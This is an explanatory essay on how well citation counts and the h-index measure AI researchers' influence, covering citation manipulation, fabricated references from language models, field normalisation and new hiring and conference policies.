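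This is some of the best evidence that citation counts in AI reflect more than luck, because the authors made their judgements before most of the citations arrived. It compares papers by the same person, usually in the same subfield, so it can't show whether a highly cited vision paper is better than a less cited theory paper.

ICML has since begun to use these rankings in peer review. Su and Su explain in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the conference adjusts review scores as little as possible to fit the author's order. For example, if four papers have scores of 8, 7, 4 and 3, but the author ranks the third above the second, the adjusted scores are 8, 5.5, 5.5 and 3. The second and third scores each change by 1.5 points. A large enough change alerts the area chair, who can reread the reviews or find another reviewer.

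The method draws on *The ICML 2023 Ranking Experiment* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which found that scores adjusted this way were closer than the raw scores to other reviewers' opinions of the same paper. The 2023 rankings came from a pilot study, so authors had little reason to misreport them. Now that rankings can affect review, authors may report them less honestly, which would make them a less reliable test of what citations measure.

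### Influence without citations

Authors eventually stop citing an idea that everyone knows. Researchers who train neural networks nearly always use backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust the network, but few cite the work that introduced it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Gerow and colleagues found signs of it in physics, where citations to a paper faded faster than its effect on the language of the field. A falling citation velocity can therefore mean that a method has failed or that it has become part of every researcher's basic training.

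Citations can also understate the influence of software. The PyTorch paper is highly cited, but many people write useful tools without publishing a paper about them, and others use the tools without citing anything. Borji adds that the h-index omits patents, teaching and mentoring. A supervisor who teaches twenty students to run careful experiments may influence hundreds of papers, but only those the supervisor co-authored count toward the supervisor's h-index.

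Companies may also keep a successful method secret, such as a better way to train AI models. The method can then affect products that millions of people use without ever being cited. If university researchers later find and publish the same method, they will get the citations.

Much of the research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, appears outside the usual venues. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a moderated website for such research, and 707 papers from arXiv. Theoretical work appeared mostly on the forum, and applied work, such as research on language models, mostly on arXiv.

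The three-to-one ratio exaggerates the forum's share of the field. Many posts are short, and the original list of arXiv papers was clearly incomplete. When Kirchner and colleagues used a classifier to search for papers they had missed, they added 4,621 more, though the classifier made some mistakes.

Databases that don't index forum posts undercount alignment research, just as journal indexes once undercounted computer science. A theorist who publishes mainly on a forum could shape how others think about a problem and still have an h-index close to zero. Someone who tests the same idea on a language model and publishes at ICLR would get the citations. The h-index therefore favours applied alignment research for reasons unrelated to its influence.

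### Why citations are still useful

The alternatives to citation counts also have problems. Surveys depend on people's memories, awards go to very few researchers, and peer review is slow and expensive. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an estimate that Britain's 2014 national research assessment, which relied mainly on expert judgement, cost almost £250 million. Anyone can look up a paper's citations in seconds and check who cited it, while outsiders can't check a confidential reference letter.

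Citations are also a more reliable measure of influence for large groups of papers than for single ones. Suppose that each citation independently has a 17.6% chance of reflecting a major influence, the average in the survey. A paper with ten citations then has about a one in seven chance of having had no major influence on anyone. A hundred such papers have 1,000 citations in total, of which usually between 150 and 200 will reflect a major influence. Citation counts are therefore quite useful for comparing two groups of that size within the same subfield.

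A hiring committee usually has a much smaller sample. Lance Fortnow, who chaired the School of Computer Science at Georgia Tech, told Communications of the ACM that he looked for candidates whose ideas led their field rather than those who extended other people's work. He said a committee has to judge that by looking at the work itself and the recommendation letters.

Larger samples don't correct errors that affect a whole subfield. If researchers there publish on a website that no database indexes, or add twenty background references to every paper, the citation counts for a thousand of the subfield's papers will be as biased as the count for one.

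## Manipulated and machine-generated citations

Researchers can also raise their own citation counts deliberately. The h-index is especially easy to raise by a point, because only citations to papers near the threshold affect it. An author with 15 papers cited well over 20 times and six cited exactly 20 times has an h-index of 20. One more citation to each of the six would raise it to 21. If the author has 3,000 citations in total, those six citations would increase the total by 0.2% and the h-index by 5%.

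The author can get all six citations by writing one new paper that cites the six old ones. Raising the h-index again, to 22, would be harder because the author would also need a 22nd paper with at least 22 citations.

Much self-citation is legitimate, since researchers build on their own earlier work. It is also fairly easy to discount because the same name appears on both papers, while citations from friends are harder to spot.

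### Citation rings

In a citation ring, researchers agree to cite one another, or use their positions as reviewers and editors to get other authors to cite the group. Retraction Watch (2026), a news site about problems in scientific publishing, reported evidence of such a network around Thippa Reddy Gadekallu, a computer scientist at Zhejiang A&F University in China with an h-index of 75. He denies any coordination.

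The main evidence comes from peer reviews that journals made public. Maria de los Ángeles Oviedo-García, an economist at the University of Seville, examined the reviews of 31 papers that, according to For Better Science (2025), Gadekallu had handled as editor. The reviewers recommended his work 35 times and his co-authors' work 79 times. One author, Hung-Wen Chiu, told Retraction Watch that both reviewers of his paper on medical images had asked him to cite the same four articles, two of them by Gadekallu. Chiu thought none was particularly relevant but added one, and Gadekallu accepted the paper five days after Chiu submitted the revision. The journal, PLOS One, dismissed Gadekallu from its editorial board in October 2024, and its publisher was still investigating in May 2026.

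Gadekallu told Retraction Watch that he often relied on collaborators as reviewers. In a reply below the article, he called this a mistake in judgment and accepted that he should have been more careful about suggesting his own papers. He also argued that asking for citations could produce a few hundred at most, while he has thousands. Gautam Srivastava, a frequent co-author at Brandon University in Canada, also denied belonging to a ring.

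Gadekallu's argument has some merit. The 114 recommendations that Oviedo-García found equal about 0.5% of his roughly 23,000 citations, and survey papers on fast-growing topics, which he often writes, can attract many citations without manipulation. But most peer reviews are confidential, so the true number of such recommendations could be much higher.

The evidence that Gadekallu's h-index rose unusually fast is also weaker than it looks. Retraction Watch reports jumps of 17, 23 and 19 points in three consecutive years, when even extraordinarily prolific researchers have gained at most about 16 in a year. However, its table lists 7,531 citations for 2022 and only 239 for 2025, which suggests that it groups citations by the year the cited paper was published. If the h-index column works the same way, the jumps show when he published his most cited papers, and his h-index may have risen more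 gradually.

His h-index also looks normal for his citation total. The square-root rule predicts about 82 for someone with 23,000 citations. David Robert Grimes, who analysed the figures for Retraction Watch, said that no test can prove manipulation and that unusual changes must be seen in context.

### Citations for sale

Some companies sell citations. In 2024 Reese Richardson, a doctoral student who investigates scientific fraud, and his colleague Nick Wise looked into an advertisement that showed clients' Google Scholar profiles before and after payment. The clients had apparently bought between 50 and 500 citations each (Richardson, 2024, *Engineering the world's highest cited cat, Larry*). One client's citations had quadrupled and their h-index had doubled, as the square-root rule would predict.

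Some of the citations came from dozens of papers in one suspicious journal. In one of these papers, the text cited nothing after reference 40, but the list continued to reference 53, and the last six entries were the client's papers. For most clients, the company used a cheaper method. It generated nonsense mathematics papers with a program called Mathgen, listed authors such as Pythagoras and Galileo, and added references to the client's papers. It uploaded the files to the networking site ResearchGate and deleted them after Google Scholar had indexed them, but Google Scholar kept the citations.

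Richardson and Wise tested the method on Larry, a cat belonging to Richardson's grandmother. They generated 12 papers by "Larry Richardson" and another 12 that each cited all of Larry's, which took about an hour. Google Scholar indexed citations to 11 of the cat's papers, giving Larry 132 citations and an h-index of 11. A week later Google Scholar removed Larry's papers, but it left the fake papers that cited the company's clients.

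The experiment is good evidence that Google Scholar was easy to manipulate in 2024. It doesn't show how many researchers buy citations, and the 18 apparent clients in the advertisement are too few for an estimate.

### References to papers that don't exist

Language models can add false references without anyone intending to cheat. A model asked for sources may combine real researchers' names with a plausible but invented title.

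In the largest audit of fabricated references in published papers, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his colleagues checked about 2.5 million open-access biomedical papers and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, they found 4,046 probable fabrications among 97.1 million references. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, a Chinese-language interview with Topaz, Lin (2026) reports that the rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

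Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports fabricated references in one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. Some of the papers contain several. Topaz told Lin that the study did not establish the cause. Language models are a likely cause, but companies that sell fake papers may also have contributed.

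Three audits cover AI conferences. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) checked papers from NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI, IJCAI and four security conferences, and reviewed every suspicious reference by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) did the same for three language conferences and their workshops. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses a scan of NeurIPS 2025 by GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software.

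| Audit | Papers checked | Share of papers with a false reference |
|---|---|---|
| The Lancet, biomedicine | 2.5 million | 0.04% in 2023, 0.36% in early 2026 |
| Xu and colleagues, AI and security | 56,381 | 0.89% on average in 2020–2024, 1.61% in 2025 |
| Sakai and colleagues, language processing | 17,842 | 0.28% in 2024, 2.59% in 2025 |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, NeurIPS | 4,841 | 1.1% in 2025 |

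AI conferences appear to have a higher rate of fabricated references than biomedicine, but the methods differ too much for a precise comparison. Practical Neurology notes that the Lancet audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, which invented papers often lack. Xu and colleagues also counted real papers cited under a badly wrong title, and the rate they found was already close to 1% before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. The rise in 2025 is therefore better evidence of the effect of language models than the total is.

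Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, allowed for these older errors. They searched for the titles of 111 million references and measured how much the share they could not find exceeded its pre-ChatGPT level. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central, the archive the Lancet audit used. The Lancet figures imply a rate of only about 0.015% in early 2026, so that audit probably missed most of the false references.

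Even if 0.39% of references are invented, they have little direct effect on citation counts. If every invented reference replaced a real one, the average count would fall by 0.4%, far less than the differences between databases. An invented reference normally adds to nobody's citation count, although it may include a real person's name. Zhao and colleagues found that the real researchers named in invented references had 58% more citations than those named in comparable genuine ones.

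False references can also create false records. Sakai and colleagues found a nonexistent ACL 2024 paper listed in Google Scholar, and another paper had cited it. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that gave the wrong title when citing AugMix, a method for making image classifiers more robust. Google Scholar showed 220 citations for that title. They traced the mistake to a citation button on the conference website OpenReview, so a language model probably didn't cause it. Unless Google Scholar merges the two titles, the real paper's count excludes those 220 citations.

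### Which real papers models recommend

The real papers that language models recommend probably matter more than the invented ones, because there are many more of them and they add to citation counts. In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 language-processing papers published in 2025. They gave six models the surrounding text and asked each to write a replacement with the same number of references. The real papers the models chose had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors had cited, depending on the model. They were also older, so wide use of such suggestions would reduce the citation velocity of new papers.

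The gap was larger where the original authors disagreed with a paper or compared their method with it. They often cited recent, little-known work in these places. Models also wrote fewer critical sentences. Between 11% and 17% of their citations expressed a contrast, compared with 19% for the human authors.

Part of the gap arises because models name famous papers correctly more often than obscure ones, and Liu and colleagues left out any reference they couldn't match to a real paper. They matched only 40% to 82% of the models' references, compared with 87% of the human ones. This matters for understanding the models but less for citation counts, since an obscure paper gains no citation when a model gets its reference wrong.

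Other experiments mostly agree. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, also found that models consistently favour highly cited papers. *Who Gets Recommended?* (2025), a study of AI and machine learning, reports that models preferred highly cited papers to less cited ones, although the papers they recommended had fewer citations than the field's most important literature, which is a very demanding comparison.

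A model that searches a database doesn't have to rely on memory, but it may still cite a narrow range of papers. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* with 120 papers on knowledge distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one). Each prompt showed a model 30 of the papers, chosen at random, and let it cite up to ten. They kept the real titles and abstracts but invented the authors' names, shuffled the years, and hid the venues and citation counts.

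All eleven models favoured much the same papers. The 12 most cited papers received 23% to 30% of each model's citations, compared with 15.6% for random choices. When eight experts did part of the same task, their combined choices were no more concentrated than chance, though this evidence is thin because one person did most of the work. Still, the result suggests that hiding citation counts wouldn't make models' choices more varied. Combining several models wouldn't help much, since the best mixture still had 55% of the excess concentration.

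Some evidence suggests that this is already affecting published papers. Zhao and colleagues studied the genuine references in papers that also contained references they couldn't find, because a model had probably suggested some of both. The genuine references tended to be to more productive and more highly cited authors than the references in similar papers. This is not conclusive, because authors who check their references carelessly might favour famous names anyway.

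If language models shift citations towards famous papers, the most-cited researchers' total citations will change more than their h-indices. But a less-cited author with an h-index of 20 and six papers at exactly 20 citations will stay at 20 if a model recommends better-known papers instead of those six.

### More papers and more references

AI writing tools also make it easier to produce papers, and each new paper adds more references. Sakai and colleagues extracted about 296,000 references from the three language conferences in 2024 and 446,000 in 2025, a rise of 51%. It is unclear how much of this growth comes from AI, but Zhao and colleagues found that researchers whose arXiv papers contained untraceable references had published much less than comparable authors before 2023, and that their relative output had nearly doubled by 2025.

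A sudden increase in output mainly benefits papers that are already out. Suppose every paper in a subfield cites 40 papers, all three years old, and output doubles one year and stays at the new level. Papers from the three years before the jump will receive an average of 80 citations, because twice as many papers will cite them. Papers published after the jump will receive 40, the same as before, because twice as many references will be spread over twice as many papers. A researcher who published just before the jump would look twice as influential as one who published just after it.

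Model-written papers can also draw citations away from human-written ones. In a second experiment, Alemohammad and colleagues added the model-written papers to the collection and repeated the process. By the last round, the 120 original papers made up 8% of the collection and received 15.6% of the citations. The models still cited the originals disproportionately often, but most citations went to model-written papers. In practice, authors and reviewers would filter out some of these papers and citations.

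### What databases filter out

No major database reliably removes manipulated citations, though some are harder to manipulate than others. Google Scholar is the most vulnerable because it indexes files that no journal has accepted. Richardson found no evidence that the company selling citations had raised its clients' counts in Scopus, although the company's advertisement mentioned Scopus. Indexing only selected journals gives less protection against citation rings, because the requested citations appear in genuine papers in ordinary journals.

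OpenAlex drops references that match none of its records, so most invented references should not appear in its counts. Sakai and colleagues found incorrect records in both Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar. Faulty publisher data can inflate counts even when the references are correct, and Retraction Watch (2025) reported that a bug at Springer Nature may have done this on a large scale.

Clarivate, which owns Web of Science, screens its annual list of highly cited researchers. *Why Citations Are Moribund* (Woelert, 2026) reports that in 2025 Clarivate excluded about 2,400 people for reasons such as implausibly high output, while about 6,900 made the list. Exclusion doesn't remove a person's citations from Web of Science, so their h-index there can stay the same.

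Little is known about whether manipulated and machine-generated citations damage some AI subfields more than others. Xu and colleagues found a false reference in 1.51% of NeurIPS papers and 0.62% of AAAI papers, but these conferences cover overlapping topics rather than separate subfields. At EMNLP 2025, Sakai and colleagues found higher rates in areas such as efficient language models and AI agents than in interpretability and evaluation, though many areas had only a few affected papers. None of the three audits covers the main conferences in computer vision, robotics or learning theory.

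Experiments suggest that the risk of invented references varies between subfields. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science, and the average share of invented ones ranged from 29% in language processing to 80% in digital libraries. Models probably do better in areas with more papers in their training data. If so, researchers in small subfields who rely on a model will get more false references and so cite fewer of their colleagues' papers.

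## Comparing researchers across subfields

The same citation count can mean different things in different subfields. Twelve citations may be good for a theory paper, while 60 may be ordinary for a computer vision paper. Evaluators often compare such papers using field normalisation, which means dividing each paper's citations by the average for papers from the same field and year, or ranking it among those papers.

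### Dividing by the average

Suppose theory papers from one year average 6 citations, and vision papers from that year average 50. A theory paper with 12 citations scores 12/6 = 2.0, and a vision paper with 60 scores 60/50 = 1.2. The vision paper has five times as many citations, but the theory paper did better relative to its own field.

A researcher's mean normalised citation score is the average of these ratios over all their papers. Elsevier calculates a similar measure, field-weighted citation impact, from Scopus. It compares each paper with others of the same year, type and subject, and counts citations from the year of publication and the next three years.

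The result depends on whether the ratios are calculated before or after combining the papers. Someone who wrote both of these papers has an average ratio of 1.6. Dividing their total citations by their total expected citations gives 72/56, or about 1.3, because the vision paper, with 50 of the 56 expected citations, gets most of the weight.

Normalisation also corrects errors that affect a whole category equally. If a database misses half of all citations to theory papers, a typical paper's count and the category average both halve, so the paper's score stays the same. Dividing by the average for the year also helps when a subfield grows suddenly. In the earlier example where a subfield's output doubled, papers from just before and just after the jump would all score 1.0.

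### Coarse and mistaken categories

The result depends heavily on which papers go into the average. If a database puts both papers in a broad "AI" category with an average of 20 citations, the theory paper's score falls from 2.0 to 0.6 and the vision paper's rises from 1.2 to 3.0. The vision paper again scores five times as high as the theory paper, as it did in raw citations, because dividing both counts by the same number doesn't correct for the difference between subfields.

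Some common categories are far too broad for AI. Ding, Lawson and Shapira (2026), in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?*, used OpenAlex's 26 fields to draw a balanced sample from all of science. The fields suit that purpose, but computer science is a single field, so normalising by field would leave every gap between AI subfields in place. OpenAlex also has finer categories, but these help only if each paper is in the right one. A vision paper misclassified as theory would score 60/6 = 10.

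Very narrow categories cause the opposite problem. A paper counts towards its own category's average, so the only paper in a category scores 1.0 whether it has two citations or two thousand.

A paper that spans two subfields has no obvious category. Suppose a paper proves a theorem about image recognition and has 30 citations. If the average is 6 citations for theory papers and 50 for vision papers, it scores 5.0 as theory and 0.6 as vision. For a paper in both categories, field-weighted citation impact uses the harmonic mean of the two averages, which here is 2/(1/6 + 1/50), or about 10.7. The paper then scores 2.8, halfway between the two separate scores. This is a reasonable compromise, but 2.8 doesn't describe the paper's standing in either community. The University of Auckland's *Responsible metrics* warns that field-weighted measures may not be appropriate for multidisciplinary research.

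Preprints can distort the averages too. Ding and colleagues excluded them because databases often have incomplete citation records for preprints, and because AI research appears as preprints more often than other research. If a category mixes preprints with conference papers, the incomplete records lower the category's average and make the conference papers look better against it than they should.

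### Recent years and short publication lists

Averages for recent years are unstable, especially in subfields where citations arrive slowly. If this year's theory papers have an average of 0.5 citations so far, a paper with one citation scores 2.0 and a paper with two scores 4.0. In a vision category with an average of 5, one more citation adds only 0.2. A single citation from a colleague could therefore double the score a hiring committee sees for a young theorist's latest work.

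Grouping papers by calendar year adds a smaller error. ICLR takes place in spring and NeurIPS in December, so an ICLR paper has about seven months longer to collect citations than a NeurIPS paper from the same year. Preprints make this difference less exact because they can be cited before the conference.

As with raw counts, a single highly cited paper can dominate a researcher's average. The Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), an initiative best known for opposing the use of journal impact factors to judge researchers, discusses this problem in its *Guidance on the responsible use of quantitative indicators in research assessment* (2024). It recommends field-weighted citation impact only for large collections, typically of thousands of papers, and considers it unsuitable for individual researchers. It also advises against reporting the measure to more than one decimal place.

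That is a severe limitation because hiring and promotion committees judge individuals. Even a prolific vision researcher with 60 papers after ten years has far fewer than DORA recommends.

### Percentiles and logarithms

Other formulas reduce the influence of very highly cited papers. A percentile rank is the share of papers in the field that have no more citations than the paper in question. A log-transformed score adds one to the paper's citation count, takes the natural logarithm, and divides the result by the field's average of that logarithm. Adding one is necessary because zero has no logarithm.

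The table applies these formulas to three of the ten papers from the earlier example, treating the ten as a complete field. The ten papers had 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 24 and 940 citations. The table also includes the ratio to the median and the z-score, which is how many standard deviations a paper's count is above the average.

| Citations | Divided by mean (100) | Divided by median (5) | z-score | Percentile rank | Log-transformed score |
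|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 940 | 9.4 | 188 | 3.0 | 100 | 3.2 |
| 24 | 0.24 | 4.8 | −0.27 | 90 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 1.2 | −0.34 | 60 | 0.9 |

The paper with 24 citations is the second most cited in its field, but its mean-based score is only 0.24 because one famous paper raised the average to 100. Its percentile rank of 90 describes its standing in the field better.

Averaging percentile ranks can mislead evaluators. Suppose one researcher wrote the papers with 940 and 0 citations, and another wrote those with 8 and 6. The first has percentile ranks of 100 and 10, which average 55, and the second has 70 and 60, which average 65. The second researcher therefore scores higher, despite having 14 citations to the first's 940. This happens because percentile ranks don't rise in proportion to citations. Going from 6 to 8 citations adds ten points, the same as going from 24 to 940.

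Tang (2025), in *How large is the error effect when summing or averaging nonlinear field*, measured how much averaging nonlinear scores such as percentile ranks changes the order of universities. The study used 2014 articles from the 1,000 universities with the most papers in each of four fields. Within a single field, dividing every paper's citations by the same average cannot change the order of the universities, so any change must come from the nonlinear formula. The correlation between universities' average percentile ranks and their average raw citations was 0.91 in physics but only 0.77 in chemistry. Lomonosov Moscow State University moved 159 places in the physics ranking, though Tang describes the overall error as relatively small.

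Researchers disagree about whether it is an error to add or average nonlinear scores. As Tang recounts, Wang argued against doing so because equal differences between these scores do not represent equal numbers of citations. Haunschild and Bornmann objected that Wang had not compared the results with outside evidence such as peer review, and Wang replied that a mathematical point needs no such evidence.

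Wang is right about the arithmetic, but Tang's comparison treats average raw citations as the correct answer, and that average has the opposite fault of depending on a few famous papers. An average percentile is a reasonable measure of how a researcher's papers usually rank, but a poor measure of the total attention they received. A committee could avoid the problem by counting how many of a candidate's papers are in the top 10% of their field and year, since a count doesn't assume that equal gaps in percentile represent equal gaps in citations.

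### Adjusting the h-index

An evaluator can also divide a researcher's h-index by the typical h-index in the subfield. In the earlier example from Hirsch's growth model, the vision researcher had an h-index of 37 after ten years and the theorist had 15. If those values are typical for that career stage in each subfield, both researchers score 1.0.

To adjust for subfield, a researcher's h-index has to be divided by the subfield's typical h-index, not its typical citation count. By the square-root rule, four times the citations means only about twice the h-index, so dividing by four would overcorrect. Career stage matters just as much. Li and colleagues found a median h-index of about 10 in all five of their AI subfields, so dividing by those medians would change almost nothing, even if senior researchers' h-indices differ widely between subfields.

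The MIT economist Glenn Ellison estimated such corrections from real careers in *Assessing Computer Scientists Using Citation Data* (2012). He collected Google Scholar citation counts for 600 associate and full professors at 29 American computer science departments in autumn 2009. He used fractional counting and assigned people to 13 specialties based on keywords on their departments' websites.

He considered a family of indices, h(a,b). A researcher's h(a,b) is the largest h such that h of their papers have at least a × h^b citations each. The ordinary h-index is h(1,1). To score 5 on h(30,1), a researcher needs five papers with at least 150 citations each. Larger values of a and b favour people with a few highly cited papers. Someone with 20 papers of 40 citations each has an ordinary h-index of 20 but an h(30,1) of 1, while someone with three papers of 200 citations each scores 3 on both.

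To choose between the indices, Ellison tested how well each one predicted where people worked. His model gives researcher i a probability of working in department j that is proportional to

N^β₀ × exp(−β₁(q − h)²)

where N is the number of researchers in department j, q is the department's estimated quality, and h is the researcher's index after adjustment for age and specialty. The two β values control how much size and the quality gap matter. An index does well if people in the same department have similar values.

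Indices that emphasise a few highly cited papers were best at predicting a researcher's department, but no index predicted it well. The best index gave a typical researcher's real department a probability of 4.3%, compared with about 4.2% for the ordinary h-index and roughly 3.8% for guessing from department size alone.

A second test compared the indices with departments' reputations. Department size and the average ordinary h-index together explained 58% of the differences in reputation, while size and h(30,1) explained 71%. Ellison chose h(30,1) because it did fairly well on both tests and is easy to calculate.

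Both tests are partly circular. If every department hired people according to the citations of their three best-known papers, colleagues would have similar scores on that measure, and it would do well on Ellison's first test even if it had nothing to do with good research. A job at a famous department may also bring citations, and people may rate a department highly because its staff are highly cited. The tests therefore identify the index that best matches past hiring and reputation, which is useful only if those were sound.

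Ellison then estimated how h(30,1) differed between specialties for people of similar age at departments of similar reputation. Compared with a miscellaneous "other" group, theorists' indices were about 16% lower, vision and speech researchers' were 17% higher, and security researchers' were 31% higher. An evaluator can adjust for these differences by dividing a theorist's index by 0.84 and a vision researcher's by 1.17. A theorist with an index of 5 and a vision researcher with an index of 7 then both have an adjusted index of about 6.

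Ellison acknowledges that the estimates are imprecise. The vision estimate is so uncertain that the true difference from the "other" group could be zero. The data also predate the deep learning boom, so the corrections are out of date for AI.

The index was noisy for individuals even after these adjustments. Department reputation, age and specialty together explained only 16% of the variation in individual indices. Either researchers in the same department differ greatly in quality, or the index measures individual quality poorly, and Ellison could not tell which. Department averages were much more reliable. A score that combined them with department size had a correlation of 0.84 with reputation.

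### Unfairness removed or differences hidden

Ellison's corrections assume that theorists and vision researchers at equally reputable departments are equally good on average. Field normalisation makes a similar assumption about papers, because it gives every subfield an average score of 1.0 regardless of what its researchers achieved.

The case for this assumption is that much of the gap between subfields comes from how long reference lists are, how fast each subfield is growing and how old the cited work is, and individual researchers deserve no credit for these. A theorist whose papers get twice the average number of citations for theory has stood out among people who faced the same conditions. Without a correction for subfield, a university that hires by citations would gradually replace its theorists with vision researchers of no greater ability.

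One argument against normalisation is that some of the gap between subfields may reflect real influence. Suppose papers in one subfield receive an average of 10 citations from their own subfield and 40 from biologists, engineers and others who use their methods. Papers in a second subfield receive 10 from their own subfield and none from outside. Normalisation gives both subfields an average of 1.0. If most of the outside citations reflect real use, the average paper in the first subfield has influenced far more people, but the normalised scores don't show this.

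Differences in ability can disappear in the same way. If a boom attracts unusually strong researchers to vision, the average vision paper becomes harder to beat, and a good researcher there may score lower than an equally good one in a quieter subfield.

Both arguments are probably right to some extent, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger. A test would need a measure of influence that works equally well in theory and vision and doesn't depend on citations. Awards don't meet that standard, because committees may favour some subfields or look at citations.

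The right measure therefore depends on the decision. Normalised scores can help a department judge which of two candidates stands out more in their own subfield, but they can't help a funder divide money between theory and vision, because normalisation sets the average of both subfields to 1.0. Citations from outside each subfield would be more informative for the funder, though they still favour work that others can easily reuse.

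### Declarations and professional advice

Many institutions have promised to rely less on such numbers. Under DORA's 2024 guidance, an organisation can still use the h-index, but is expected to explain how it gives a meaningful picture of one person's work and how the organisation allows for age, career breaks and discipline. The guidance also advises against using citations to compare researchers in dissimilar fields. A committee that ranked a theorist and a vision researcher by their h-indices would have trouble meeting either standard.

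The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) dates from an agreement of July 2022, which more than 800 research organisations, funders and other bodies have since accepted. Its members commit to basing assessment mainly on qualitative judgement, with peer review at the centre, and to no longer using the h-index as a proxy for quality and impact, according to CoARA's *The Commitments*. The agreement still allows the "responsible" use of numbers, which leaves members considerable freedom.

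In North America, the Computing Research Association, which represents nearly 300 university departments, laboratories and companies, has given similar advice since 2015. It recommends judging job candidates mainly by their best one or two publications, and tenure candidates by their best three to five. It based this advice on interviews with the heads of more than 75 academic and industry units.

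In CRA's more recent advice, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers*, Amato, Daescu and colleagues (2025) address subfields directly. They point out that a PhD produces two or three papers in some areas, while students in others publish several a year. They recommend that tenure documents describe the standards of the candidate's own area. Swarthmore College's computer science department gives the CRA document to the college's tenure committee, according to its *CS Department Tenure Guidelines*.

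A longer guide from the same group, *Hiring and Promotion Guidance for Computing Researchers* (2025), suggests asking for about three letters when hiring and four or five for a promotion. It recommends sending each letter writer a few representative publications and information about the candidate's resources and teaching load. The group believes evaluators count papers partly because there are now too many to read, and selecting only a few makes reading practical again.

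Evaluators may not always follow such advice. Lance Fortnow told Communications of the ACM in 2016 that he followed CRA's recommendations, under which candidates submit a single paper. Looking back in 2026, he was not sure anyone always read the paper.

The practice seems more common in Europe. Research funders in Germany and the Netherlands limit the number of publications an applicant can attach, and the European Research Council allows up to ten. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has served on asked applicants for three papers. Some committee members still counted papers, she says, but they usually stopped when colleagues reminded them that the institution had signed DORA. However, only one or two of the jobs she had applied for herself used the three-paper format.

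### Theoretical computer science in 2026

This question has become urgent for theorists because AI can now prove theorems and write the papers. STOC is one of the two main theory conferences, and its *Explaining the New Policies* warns that people can use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problems or their motivation. STOC had about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and its public list has 1,665.

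For 2027, STOC limits each author to five submissions and makes all submissions public under their authors' names. Authors must also provide a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

The rules address output at one conference but may have little effect on citation counts. STOC's call for papers requires authors to post every submission on arXiv, so a rejected paper's references can still add to other people's counts on Google Scholar. A general surge in theory papers would also favour papers published just before it, making raw counts less fair even within theory.

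The machine learning conference ICLR also has a limit for 2027, but a much looser one of 20 papers per author. People who have never published at a major AI conference may submit only one. According to STOC's organisers, ICLR received about 60,000 submissions, up from 20,000 the year before. The difference between the limits fits the general pattern that machine learning researchers publish more than theorists, although the two conferences also differ greatly in size.

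STOC's rules could create new kinds of unfairness. *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), a post on Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, warns that the five-paper limit might hurt students whose supervisor is involved in many projects, and that videos might disadvantage non-native English speakers. STOC describes the rules as experiments. FOCS, the other main theory conference, may also make changes. Its organisers are surveying theorists about how it should adapt, according to Scott Aaronson's introduction to Braverman's *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026).

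A group of theory faculty has proposed a similar change in hiring. In a statement quoted by Fortnow (2026) in *How Will We Judge?*, they ask departments to consider at most three works from July 2026 onwards, chosen by the candidate. Departments may still consider any number of earlier works. The group also asks departments to test more thoroughly whether candidates understand their own papers, for example by having them explain the mathematics at a blackboard.

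An h-index that counted only those three works could never exceed 3, so the proposal makes the index pointless for recent research. It also removes most of the benefit of using AI to produce dozens of papers. But people who published a lot before July 2026 keep their long lists, while someone who began a PhD that autumn can offer only three papers. This imbalance seems tolerable in a transitional rule and will matter less as the older papers age.

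Fortnow supports the guidelines but doubts some of the other evidence committees use. Theorists list authors alphabetically, which hides who did what. If committees start to judge people by their statements about AI use, authors will word those statements carefully. Many recommendation letters now seem to be AI-generated. He also asks why it took AI to make departments put quality ahead of quantity.

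Reading three papers by each researcher avoids the need to normalise citation metrics, but it doesn't fully solve the problem of comparing subfields. A committee of vision researchers may be unable to judge a proof, and experts in one subfield may write more generous letters than experts in another. A department choosing between a theorist and a vision researcher still has to decide how much it values each kind of work.

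Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the conclusions of 32 mathematicians who met in October. They want departments to give more credit for clear explanations, new questions and computer-checked proofs, and less for being first to prove a result, especially when AI could have produced the proof with little effort. They also recommend that papers using a result cite whichever source will help the reader most. If authors follow that advice, many of a theorem's citations could go to whoever explained it best instead of whoever first proved it.
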